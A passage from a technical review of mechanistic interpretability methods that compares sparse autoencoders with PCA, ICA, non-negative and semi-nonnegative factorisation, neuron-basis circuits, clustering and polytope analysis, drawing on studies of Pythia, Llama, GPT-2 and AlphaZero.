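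They then placed five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions in the cluster. For the smallest cluster, it reached 80 percent at $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster and stayed above 80 percent almost throughout.

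Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, to handle both difficulties. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance $d_i$ from the activation vector to prototype $i$. The latent strengths are

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d)$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale factor, and Sparsemax projects onto the lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Only latents with nearby prototypes are active, and their number can vary from input to input. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it also had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower. In an image model, DINOv2, its best latents scored higher than those of the other designs on all ten classes of picture, and perfectly on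 a few, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

These results show that each design has blind spots, but not how much they matter in language models. The researchers built SpaDE for the two properties they tested, so its success is not surprising. They also considered only mutually exclusive concepts. SpaDE relies on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes split a single cluster. Choosing the right design also requires some knowledge of how the network arranges its concepts, which is often what the researcher is trying to discover. Methods that use few features have the same problem. A principal component is also a weighted sum of the neurons, so a threshold on it can't isolate the middle of three strengths.

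### Features of the activations or features of the model

All these objections concern the structure that an SAE can find in a layer's activation vectors. Some researchers think the problem begins earlier, with the decision to study the vectors apart from the rest of the network. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the vectors. One could define them precisely as the set of features that describes the vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that the network uses in its computations. One could look for them by finding the features that give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with the fewest connections between features. A method that uses only activation vectors is likely to find features of the activations, and there are several reasons to think these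 will differ from features of the model.

The activations can contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of them. In the data, all the points $(x, y)$ lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent. The curve will still be visible in the activations, perhaps in a distorted form, and a researcher might think the network uses it. Real text and images contain far more statistical structure than any network could learn to use, and much of it will pass through the layers in the same way. Explaining everything in a layer's activations could therefore be harder than explaining the network.

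Even when the network uses a pattern, it may divide the pattern up differently than an SAE does. For example, an SAE with 500 latents can approximate a curve that winds through ten dimensions well by assigning each latent to a short segment. SAEs do something like this to the signal for a token's position at the input of GPT-2 small. But the network might represent the same curve with only 100 directions, many of them in the few segments that matter for its predictions. Some of the 500 latents might resemble some of the 100 directions, but most would not. The activation vectors don't indicate which segments matter.

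The third difficulty concerns features that combine. Suppose that a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and that later layers use colour and shape separately. The activation vector for each object is then the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction:

$$a_{\text{red square}} = f_{\text{red}} + f_{\text{square}}$$

An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every vector perfectly in two ways. It can use one latent each for red, blue, square and circle, so that two are active on every input. Or it can use one latent for each combination of colour and shape, such as red square, so that only one is active. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even though the network uses the first. Adjusting the sparsity penalty is unlikely to help, since the second solution is at least as accurate and always sparser.

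Latents that stand for whole objects make the network's computation harder to follow. A later neuron that detects red has a single connection to the colour features. If the latents stand for whole objects, the same neuron has one connection to "red square" and another to "red circle", and with ten shapes it would have ten. The researcher could design an SAE that prefers to separate colour from shape, but this would require knowing in advance that the network separates them. The sparsest description depends on the data, and the network may not use it. In other data, the separate features might be the sparser description even though the network used the combinations.

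Finally, the computation itself can leave by-products in the activations. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads their activation vector $h$ through a single weighted sum, $w \cdot h \approx x^2$, so the nine dimensions perpendicular to $w$ have no effect on the output. Yet as $x$ changes, $h$ traces a curve that bends through several of the ten dimensions. Principal component analysis and SAEs will return directions that describe this curve well, but probably not $w$ itself.

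In this example, a researcher could find $w$ by looking at the next layer's weights. Finding it would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition, with ten neurons to each function. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. The activation vectors for each function occupy a ten-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces overlap, but only one direction in each may matter to the next layer. An SAE would return many directions, a lot of them active on roughly the right inputs. These directions might look interpretable from the texts that activate them, yet have effects on the next layer that make little sense.

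The last example assumes superposition, so this argument doesn't show that superposition is false. It also counts against principal component analysis and clustering as much as against SAEs. In the example of coloured shapes, a clustering algorithm set to find four clusters would return the four types of object. If colour varies more strongly than shape, principal component analysis would return a colour axis followed by a shape axis. These axes happen to match the network, but the analysis would return the same ones if later layers responded only to the four combinations. Switching to a few-feature method therefore doesn't solve the problem. Methods that use the rest of the network, or that split its weights, are attempts to supply the missing information.

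One reply is that researchers can test features after finding them. If changing a latent's strength changes the output as expected, the network must use that direction in some way. This test should expose patterns that are in the data but irrelevant to the network, like the unused curve. A reliable test would also help researchers compare and improve methods. However, a causal test is better at rejecting bad candidates than at identifying the right one, because a direction that is merely close to a feature of the model will also change the output, and it is often unclear what change the true feature should produce.

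Another reply is that researchers may not need the network's own features. Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it represents redness and squareness separately. The researcher can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of red, so the description is accurate but less convenient. On this view, the aim is to translate the network's activity into human concepts, which need not match the network's features one for one. Missing some of the concepts altogether would be a more serious failure.

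But much of this reply also applies to single neurons. They describe the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature that is a direction is some combination of them. A researcher could in principle find the right combinations by studying how later layers use the neurons, but finding them is the purpose of a decomposition method. The reply works only if SAE latents are much easier to understand than neurons, and the scores researchers use to show this are less informative than they seem.

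### Interpretable latents from random networks

If SAE latents correspond to features that a network has learned, an SAE should do much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active on each token.

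They compared five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model. The second replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The fourth was the model before training. The fifth, a control, kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the network received no consistent information about the text.

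Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. As in the scoring by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model explained each latent and then applied its explanation to other text. This time, though, the model was given examples with some tokens marked, and judged whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

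In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The SAEs' reconstructions were also broadly as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. The results were much the same when the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much data for a subset of the models, and when they varied the number of latents for a 160-million-parameter model. But random versions of the smallest model scored relatively poorly. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

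The latents in the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In one of the random networks, a latent in layer 20 responded to the token "Stark", whether in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company or in Tony Stark. This requires no learning, because the same token always enters the network as the same vector and leaves a recognisable trace. In the trained model, a latent in layer 12 responded to prepositions in Spanish and Italian, and scored 0.97.

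Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or two tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones. In the largest trained model, two randomly chosen latents from the first layer had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and two from layer 24 had 0.74 and 0.45. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to a wide range of tokens and were still easy to explain. So the SAEs did find something that training had produced, but the average score did not show it. The researchers do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models, and they describe entropy as only an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is.

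They offer two possible explanations for the high scores. The first is that the input data is already in superposition, and a random network preserves this. Suppose that an input vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, plus a little noise. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and their strengths as a mostly zero vector $z$. After multiplication by any weight matrix $W$,

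$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The result is still a sparse sum with the same strengths, but its directions are now the columns of $WD$. An SAE could find these directions even though $W$ is random. The equation leaves out the network's nonlinear steps, but in a small example the researchers found that the structure also remained after a ReLU.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser or create new sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 features, with about five features in each vector. They also generated Gaussian random vectors with the same mean and spread but no features. SAEs gave much sparser descriptions of the first set than of the second. The researchers then passed both sets through a random two-layer network, and the difference almost disappeared. The outputs had fairly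 sparse descriptions even when the inputs contained no features. GloVe word vectors also became sparser after passing through a random network. The experiments support both explanations, and the researchers leave open which one matters more in transformers.

If the first explanation is right, superposition is real but may be partly a property of language that the network passes along. If the second is right, an SAE can give a sparse description of vectors that have no underlying features, and its success is poor evidence for superposition. In either case, researchers need to compare trained networks with random ones before they can attribute interpretable latents to learning. Language may also be a special case. Heap and colleagues mention work by Karvonen and others on models of chess games, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random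 ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment by keeping the trained network and making parts of the SAE random. One version keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE, while another does the same with the encoder directions. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when researchers used a few latents to predict whether a concept was present. The study also tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance.

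The partly random SAEs did just as well as the fully trained ones (0.73 versus 0.72) at causal editing, where researchers change latents to change the model's output. This weakens the reply that causal tests can separate features of the model from features of the activations. With enough latents to choose from, some random directions will apparently be close enough to the right one to pass these tests.

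## Few directions: principal components, matrix factorisation and neurons

Researchers are less likely to mistake random directions for real features when they work with far fewer candidates. Those who use few-feature methods usually look for only a few dozen or a few hundred directions, so they can inspect every one by hand, which nobody can do with 34 million latents. These methods also take little compute. Principal component analysis, for example, needs no training run, and the only setting to choose is the number of components.

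Many questions can be answered without a complete list of features. To find out whether a chess program tracks threats, a researcher only has to find the directions for threats. Choosing which short list of directions to use is harder, because many different lists reconstruct the same activation vectors equally well.

### Singular values and principal components

Suppose a researcher has collected $n$ activation vectors with $d$ entries each, and has stacked them as the rows of a matrix $A$. The researcher wants $k$ directions, which form the rows of a matrix $F$, and a table $C$ with the strength of each direction on each input. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared errors over all entries:

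$$\min_{C,\,F}\ \lVert A - CF \rVert^2$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem exactly. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, the $u_i$ record how much of each direction is present on each input, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the size of each piece. According to the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best approximation with $k$ directions consists of the $k$ largest pieces. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same procedure after subtracting the average activation vector.

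The solutions are also nested. Hänni and colleagues point out that computing one more direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so a researcher who doesn't know the true number of features can start with a few directions and add more.

However, the theorem settles less than it seems to. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$,

$$CF = (CR)(R^{-1}F)$$

so the directions in $R^{-1}F$ reconstruct the activations exactly as well as those in $F$. The reconstruction error determines the subspace that the directions span, but not the directions themselves. SVD picks one set by requiring the directions to be perpendicular and sorting them by size. Nothing guarantees that a network's features have these properties. Two features whose directions are not perpendicular can't both be principal components. Even perpendicular features can come out mixed if they vary by the same amount, because any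 two perpendicular axes in their plane then fit equally well.

Sorting by variance also works against rare features. A feature that appears with strength 1 on one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. A direction that fluctuates on every token with a standard deviation of only 0.03 has nearly the same variance. The rare feature will therefore rank low, even if it is decisive when it appears. This may partly explain why PCA has done poorly in independent benchmarks.

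One way to avoid these problems is to use SVD only to find the subspace. Hänni and colleagues describe how, in 2017, Raghu and others kept enough directions in each of two layers to account for 99 percent of that layer's variance. Raghu's group then chose new directions within the two subspaces so that those in one layer correlated as strongly as possible with those in the other.

SVD can also decompose a weight matrix, which requires no activation data. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried this on GPT-2. They converted the singular vectors, the directions that make up each piece of the decomposition, into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary and reported that many picked out groups of related tokens. But the singular values rank directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, even if real inputs seldom point that way. The vectors must again be perpendicular and limited in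 number. The parameter subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues are also rank-one but have neither restriction.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses among the equally good lists by assuming that the features vary independently. If two independent features are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the activation vectors fill a parallelogram whose sides run along the two feature directions. Subtracting the mean and rescaling the principal components turns the parallelogram into a square, tilted at an unknown angle. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the two coordinates independent, which lines the axes up with the sides of the square.

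If the features were normally distributed instead, the rescaled points would form a round cloud. The cloud would look the same under every rotation, so ICA could not recover the features. Sparse features are far from normally distributed, and in this respect they suit ICA well.

ICA provably recovers the features when its assumptions hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives two reasons to doubt that they hold in neural networks. The features may not be independent, and classical ICA assumes exactly as many features as dimensions, although extensions can handle more.

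The review also cites 2026 work by Liu and Han, who found that ICA can perform about as well as SAEs. They argue that earlier studies may have underrated ICA because those studies used classical implementations poorly suited to the scale and statistics of neural network activations. If so, part of SAEs' lead over ICA in the study by Cunningham and colleagues came from better optimisation, and is weak evidence of how many features there are. The review leaves open whether ICA is merely a useful baseline or has much unused potential.

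### Non-negative factorisation and AlphaZero

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the same error as SVD, but doesn't allow negative numbers in either $C$ or $F$. This suits a layer that ends in a ReLU, where all activations are zero or positive. A direction with negative entries could never be the only active feature there, because the activation vector would then have negative entries too. The restriction also makes the results easier to read, because each activation vector is a sum of features, with none subtracted.

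A drawback of NMF is that its factors depend on how many the researcher asks for. Suppose that half of a layer's activation vectors are $(2,1)$ and the other half are $(1,2)$. SVD first returns the direction $(1,1)$, and adds $(1,-1)$ if the researcher asks for a second direction. NMF with one factor also returns $(1,1)$, but with two factors it can reconstruct the data perfectly using $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and $(1,1)$ is no longer one of the factors. Hänni and colleagues warn that NMF may find the true features only if the researcher chooses the right number of factors.

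The two-factor solution isn't unique either. The factors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are just as accurate, since $(2,1)$ is twice the first plus once the second. Choosing between the two pairs requires further knowledge. If the researcher knows that each feature sometimes occurs alone, the factors must be $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, because no activation vector points along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Under a condition of this kind, called separability, NMF has a unique solution. Finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, so practical algorithms look only for a local optimum, which can depend on the starting point.

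*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and others, 2021) applied NMF to activations from one of the network's 20 blocks. McGrath and others ran the network on 10,000 positions and treated each of the 64 squares as a separate example, which gave 640,000 activation vectors with 256 entries each. They tried various numbers of factors and chose 36. NMF then returned a 640,000 by 36 table of coefficients and 36 directions with 256 entries each, about 23 million numbers in total, compared with 164 million in the original matrix.

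To interpret a factor, they took a chess position and shaded each square according to the factor's coefficient there. Hänni and colleagues describe similar work on other networks. In an agent trained to play a video game, one factor responded to coins and another to the agent or an enemy moving right. A language model had factors for pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words at the beginning of the text. These categories are broad, as one would expect with so few factors.

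The factorisation also helped McGrath and others interpret poor results from probes, which they had mostly used elsewhere in the study. Probes are simple regressions that try to predict a concept chosen in advance from the activations. When a probe for a complicated concept such as "threats" does badly, the network may not compute threats at all, or it may compute them but weigh them differently from the chess engine that supplied the reference values. The factorisation and the probes together indicated that the network does compute threats.

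The factorisation also showed the set of possible moves developing over several layers. This fits the architecture, in which each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a bishop's move across the board. The agreement is some evidence that the factors reflect what the network does, although judging a factor by its shaded squares is informal.

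A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), used a more demanding test. It found new chess concepts with a different unsupervised method, illustrated each one with puzzles, and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply them. Tests like this take a lot of expert time, so they are practical only when the list of concepts is short.

### Finding groups of neurons

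Neurons in modern language models often take negative values, so applying ordinary NMF to them requires altering the data first. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) instead uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF). This keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows the feature directions to have entries of either sign.

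They apply it to MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. An MLP layer computes an activation $a_i$ for each neuron. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $v_i$, and the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $h$ is the layer's input. A direction $z$ in the space of neuron activations is then a recipe for combining neurons. Adding up their output vectors in the same proportions, as $\sum_i z_i v_i$, gives the direction's effect on the rest of the model.

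Shafran and colleagues arrange the activation vectors as the columns of $A$ and look for an approximation $A \approx ZY$. The columns of $Z$ are the $k$ features, and $Y$ contains their non-negative strengths on each token. They start from random values and alternate between two steps. With $Y$ fixed, finding the best $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top \left(Y Y^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

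where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. With $Z$ fixed, they multiply each entry of $Y$ by a correction:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\, Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\, Y}}$$

Here $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $X$ and sets the rest to zero, while $[X]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The multiplication $\odot$, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. Nothing under the square root is negative, so $Y$ can't become negative. A positive entry stops changing when the numerator equals the denominator, which happens when $Z^\top A = Z^\top Z\,Y$, the usual condition for a least-squares optimum.

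At each training step, the algorithm also keeps only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each column of $Z$ and sets the others to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each feature. The method's sparsity, unlike an SAE's, limits the number of neurons in each feature rather than the number of features active on a given token.

The main experiments used 100 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with further tests on GPT-2 Small and with 200, 300 and 400 features. The training data consisted of only 200 sentences, ten about each of 20 concepts, written by GPT-4o-mini. Shafran and colleagues compared the results with those from the publicly available Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs, which other researchers had trained on the outputs of MLP layers. They also compared them with results from small SAEs with 100 latents, trained on the same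 200 sentences as semi-NMF.

The first comparison tested whether features detect the concepts they seem to represent. GPT-4o-mini described what each feature's most strongly activating inputs had in common. The researchers then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activation vector. They averaged these values over each set of five and computed

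$$S_{CD} = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A score of zero means the feature doesn't distinguish the two sets. More than 75 percent of the semi-NMF features scored above zero across the layers and models tested. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer, though scores varied a lot between features. Overall, semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it outperformed the small SAEs. More features generally improved the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma they made them worse, possibly because there were more features than meaningful concepts at that layer.

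The second comparison tested steering. The researchers gave each model the opening words "I think that" and amplified one feature while it continued the text. They tried seven strengths in each of two directions and generated eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and, separately, for fluency. Each feature's final score was the harmonic mean of these two scores at its best setting.

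Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a known concept. But semi-NMF's average scores in Llama were not high, ranging from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. The first layer scored low mainly because changes that early in the model made its output less fluent.

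The comparison was uneven. The semi-NMF features came from sentences written to illustrate 20 nameable concepts, while the researchers picked 100 latents at random from each public SAE, which has far more latents and has to cover all kinds of text. The small SAEs used the same data as semi-NMF but were hard to train. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them with different settings and found that weak regularisation left latents active too often, while strong regularisation left many that were never active. Semi-NMF seems to work much better than SAEs with very little data, which is useful, but this doesn't show that it would do better with billions of tokens.

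The experiment also can't separate the benefit of non-negative coefficients from the benefit of limiting each feature to a few neurons, because it didn't include PCA or ICA. Shafran and colleagues left them out because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. But in a test of the sparsity setting, keeping 10 percent of the neurons in each feature instead of 1 percent lowered the steering score in layer 23 from 0.45 to 0.34, so small groups of neurons appear to work better than large ones.

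The features are explicit groups of neurons, so a researcher can see which neurons they share. Shafran and colleagues found that GPT-2's features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the next-token scores (logits) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six days.

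The researchers then applied semi-NMF repeatedly, factorising the features themselves into fewer and fewer groups. In GPT-2 Small, the features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and then for days in general. The researchers repeated this in Llama with a wider range of concepts. In Llama, the broad features promoted on average 46 percent of the tokens that their narrower features promoted most strongly, compared with 5 percent for unrelated features.

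This suggests another explanation of feature splitting in SAEs. When a larger SAE replaces one latent for weekdays with seven latents for single days, the split may reflect how the model combines shared and specialised neurons, so it need not be an artefact of the SAE's training. Sharing can also make neurons polysemantic, since a core neuron that contributes to seven weekday features will respond to all seven days.

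Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 features, and they say that scaling up would take more engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Shafran and Geva helped write, describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

### Using the neurons themselves

The simplest short list of directions is the neurons themselves, which require no training to obtain and have no reconstruction error. Researchers have usually rejected this option because neurons are polysemantic. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give this reason in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* for not analysing MLP neurons directly. They instead use transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

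Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers dismissed neurons too early. They study circuits, small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a particular task. If neurons were a bad unit, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of SAE latents.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure of performance, $m$, is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

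$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with all units set to their averages. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the units in the circuit to their averages. The same ratio should then be 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. They selected units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

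Neurons did far better than in earlier work, for two reasons. The first is that Arora and colleagues measured neuron activations at the point where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, after the model has added up the neurons' output vectors, where the axes have no special meaning. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap with SAEs.

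The second reason is a better way of estimating which neurons matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the effect of small changes at several points between two versions of an input, such as a singular and a plural sentence. It is slow and can be inaccurate. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the network as linear around one particular input. It holds the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at their current values, and then scores each neuron by

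$$\text{score}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two versions. This takes one backward pass through the network, compared with ten in their version of integrated gradients. The linear approximation only serves to choose the neurons, and the final tests use the original model.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, and were about as small as the circuits made of SAE latents. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so these circuits used less than 0.05% of them. Neurons also compared well when the researchers chose them without paired sentences, and tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusions.

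Arora and colleagues then studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced this kind of reasoning using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 257 neurons for the Dallas question. To interpret the neurons, they used automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had published in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the Anthropic study.

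Changing the strength of a group usually had the expected effect. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Of the six groups, only the one for the concept of a state could not change the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

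The causal effects are more convincing than the labels. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups the earlier study had found. Some neurons fit their group's label only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These neurons may well be polysemantic and still help trace this particular answer.

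The results are also compatible with superposition. In the earlier example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function uses ten neurons, so a task that needs 20 of the functions would involve at most 200 neurons. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

Using neurons also does not assume that the model as a whole has few features. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but their output vectors go into a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. The neurons therefore provide one direction per dimension in the MLP layer's own activation space, but 3.5 per dimension in the residual stream. This could partly explain why they work so much better than the axes of the layer's output, although Arora and colleagues credit the nonlinear function.

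The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance, because a small circuit can perform the task well and still misrepresent how the model works. The post's evidence comes from models trained to have very few nonzero weights and from a particular algorithm for pruning them. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect in an ordinary model and also check what happens when the circuit is removed, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to their work. But they too judge a circuit mainly by whether it reproduces the right output.

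The study does undermine the usual argument for training an SAE before looking for circuits. Arora and colleagues note that recent work on circuits hasn't included neuron activations as a baseline, so nobody knows how much the SAEs and transcoders contributed. They recommend comparing every new dictionary learning method against this baseline.

They also acknowledge that neuron circuits are still hard to read. A list of 200 neurons is short, but when they included the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80 percent faithfulness. A person can't follow a diagram of that size, and the researchers call for principled ways to cluster the neurons in a circuit.

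## Clusters, regions and subspaces instead of single directions

Principal components, matrix factors and neurons all describe an activation vector as a list of directions with a strength for each. This works badly for concepts like weekdays arranged in a circle, where a position takes two numbers to describe. It also works badly when a concept corresponds to the middle of three strengths along one direction, because no single threshold can isolate it. Some researchers therefore use regions of activation space, where a vector's meaning depends on its location, or subspaces with several dimensions, whose coordinates have to be interpreted together.

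### Clustering activation vectors

The simplest way to find regions is to cluster the activation vectors. In K-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of clusters $K$, and the algorithm searches for $K$ centres $\mu_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \min_k \lVert a_n - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

K-means starts from a guess at the cluster centres, then alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres, so the process settles, but the result depends on the starting guess and may be poor.

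Clusters can separate the three strengths along the shared direction. With centres at 1, 2 and 3, the middle cluster covers everything between 1.5 and 2.5. Clustering also requires no assumption about the number of features, since $K$ can be above or below the number of dimensions.

Clustering assumes that each vector belongs to a single cluster, which is a problem when features combine. Suppose a layer represents ten independent features, each either on or off. Ten directions can describe every vector, but there are 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own cluster centre. With 30 features, there are more than a billion combinations, too many to manage. The list of clusters also doesn't show which clusters share a feature. Overlap between features causes no special difficulty, as long as different combinations produce different vectors.

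### Regions where the network is linear

K-means finds clusters in the data, even if the network processes two of them identically. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) instead derives regions from the network's own weights.

Their starting point is that a ReLU neuron is either on or off, and a flat boundary in the layer's input space separates the two cases. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. For one hidden layer, the output is

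$$f(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Crossing a boundary changes $D$, and with it the linear map. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals 0 when $x$ is negative, $x$ between 0 and 1, and $2x-1$ above 1. It has three regions. The fourth on-off pattern never occurs, because the second neuron can't be on while the first is off.

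*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that in deeper networks, too, the inputs that share an on-off pattern always form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. This is because, for a given pattern, each neuron's state amounts to linear inequalities in the input. Black and colleagues label each polytope with its pattern, a list of ones and zeros that they call a spline code. The code identifies a region of the input space and records an input's path through the later layers.

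Polytopes help explain why directions are only partly reliable. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah. In a fully linear network, scaling would not have changed the label. Within one polytope, a direction should keep its meaning as its strength changes, but across a boundary it may mean something else. A researcher could therefore use the boundaries to find where an interpretation of a direction stops being valid.

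A polysemantic direction might also pass through several regions that each have one meaning. Black and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and language models. They report that polytopes can identify such regions, and that the density of polytope boundaries reflects the borders between meanings.

The polytope view assumes that the network is piecewise linear, though researchers can extend it approximately to smoother activation functions such as GELU. It doesn't assume anything about the number of features, and it is compatible with superposition. Superposition depends on the boundaries between polytopes, because the ReLU thresholds that create them also suppress interference.

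The main drawback is the number of regions. A network with $N$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^N$ on-off patterns. Fewer occur in practice, but the number still grows exponentially, so in a large network most inputs probably fall in different polytopes. A list of polytopes would describe the network exactly but be no easier to understand than the weights. Researchers have to group similar polytopes, and the results depend heavily on how they do it. Black and colleagues accept that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and are worth using only if they lead to better predictions.

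### Mixtures of factor analysers

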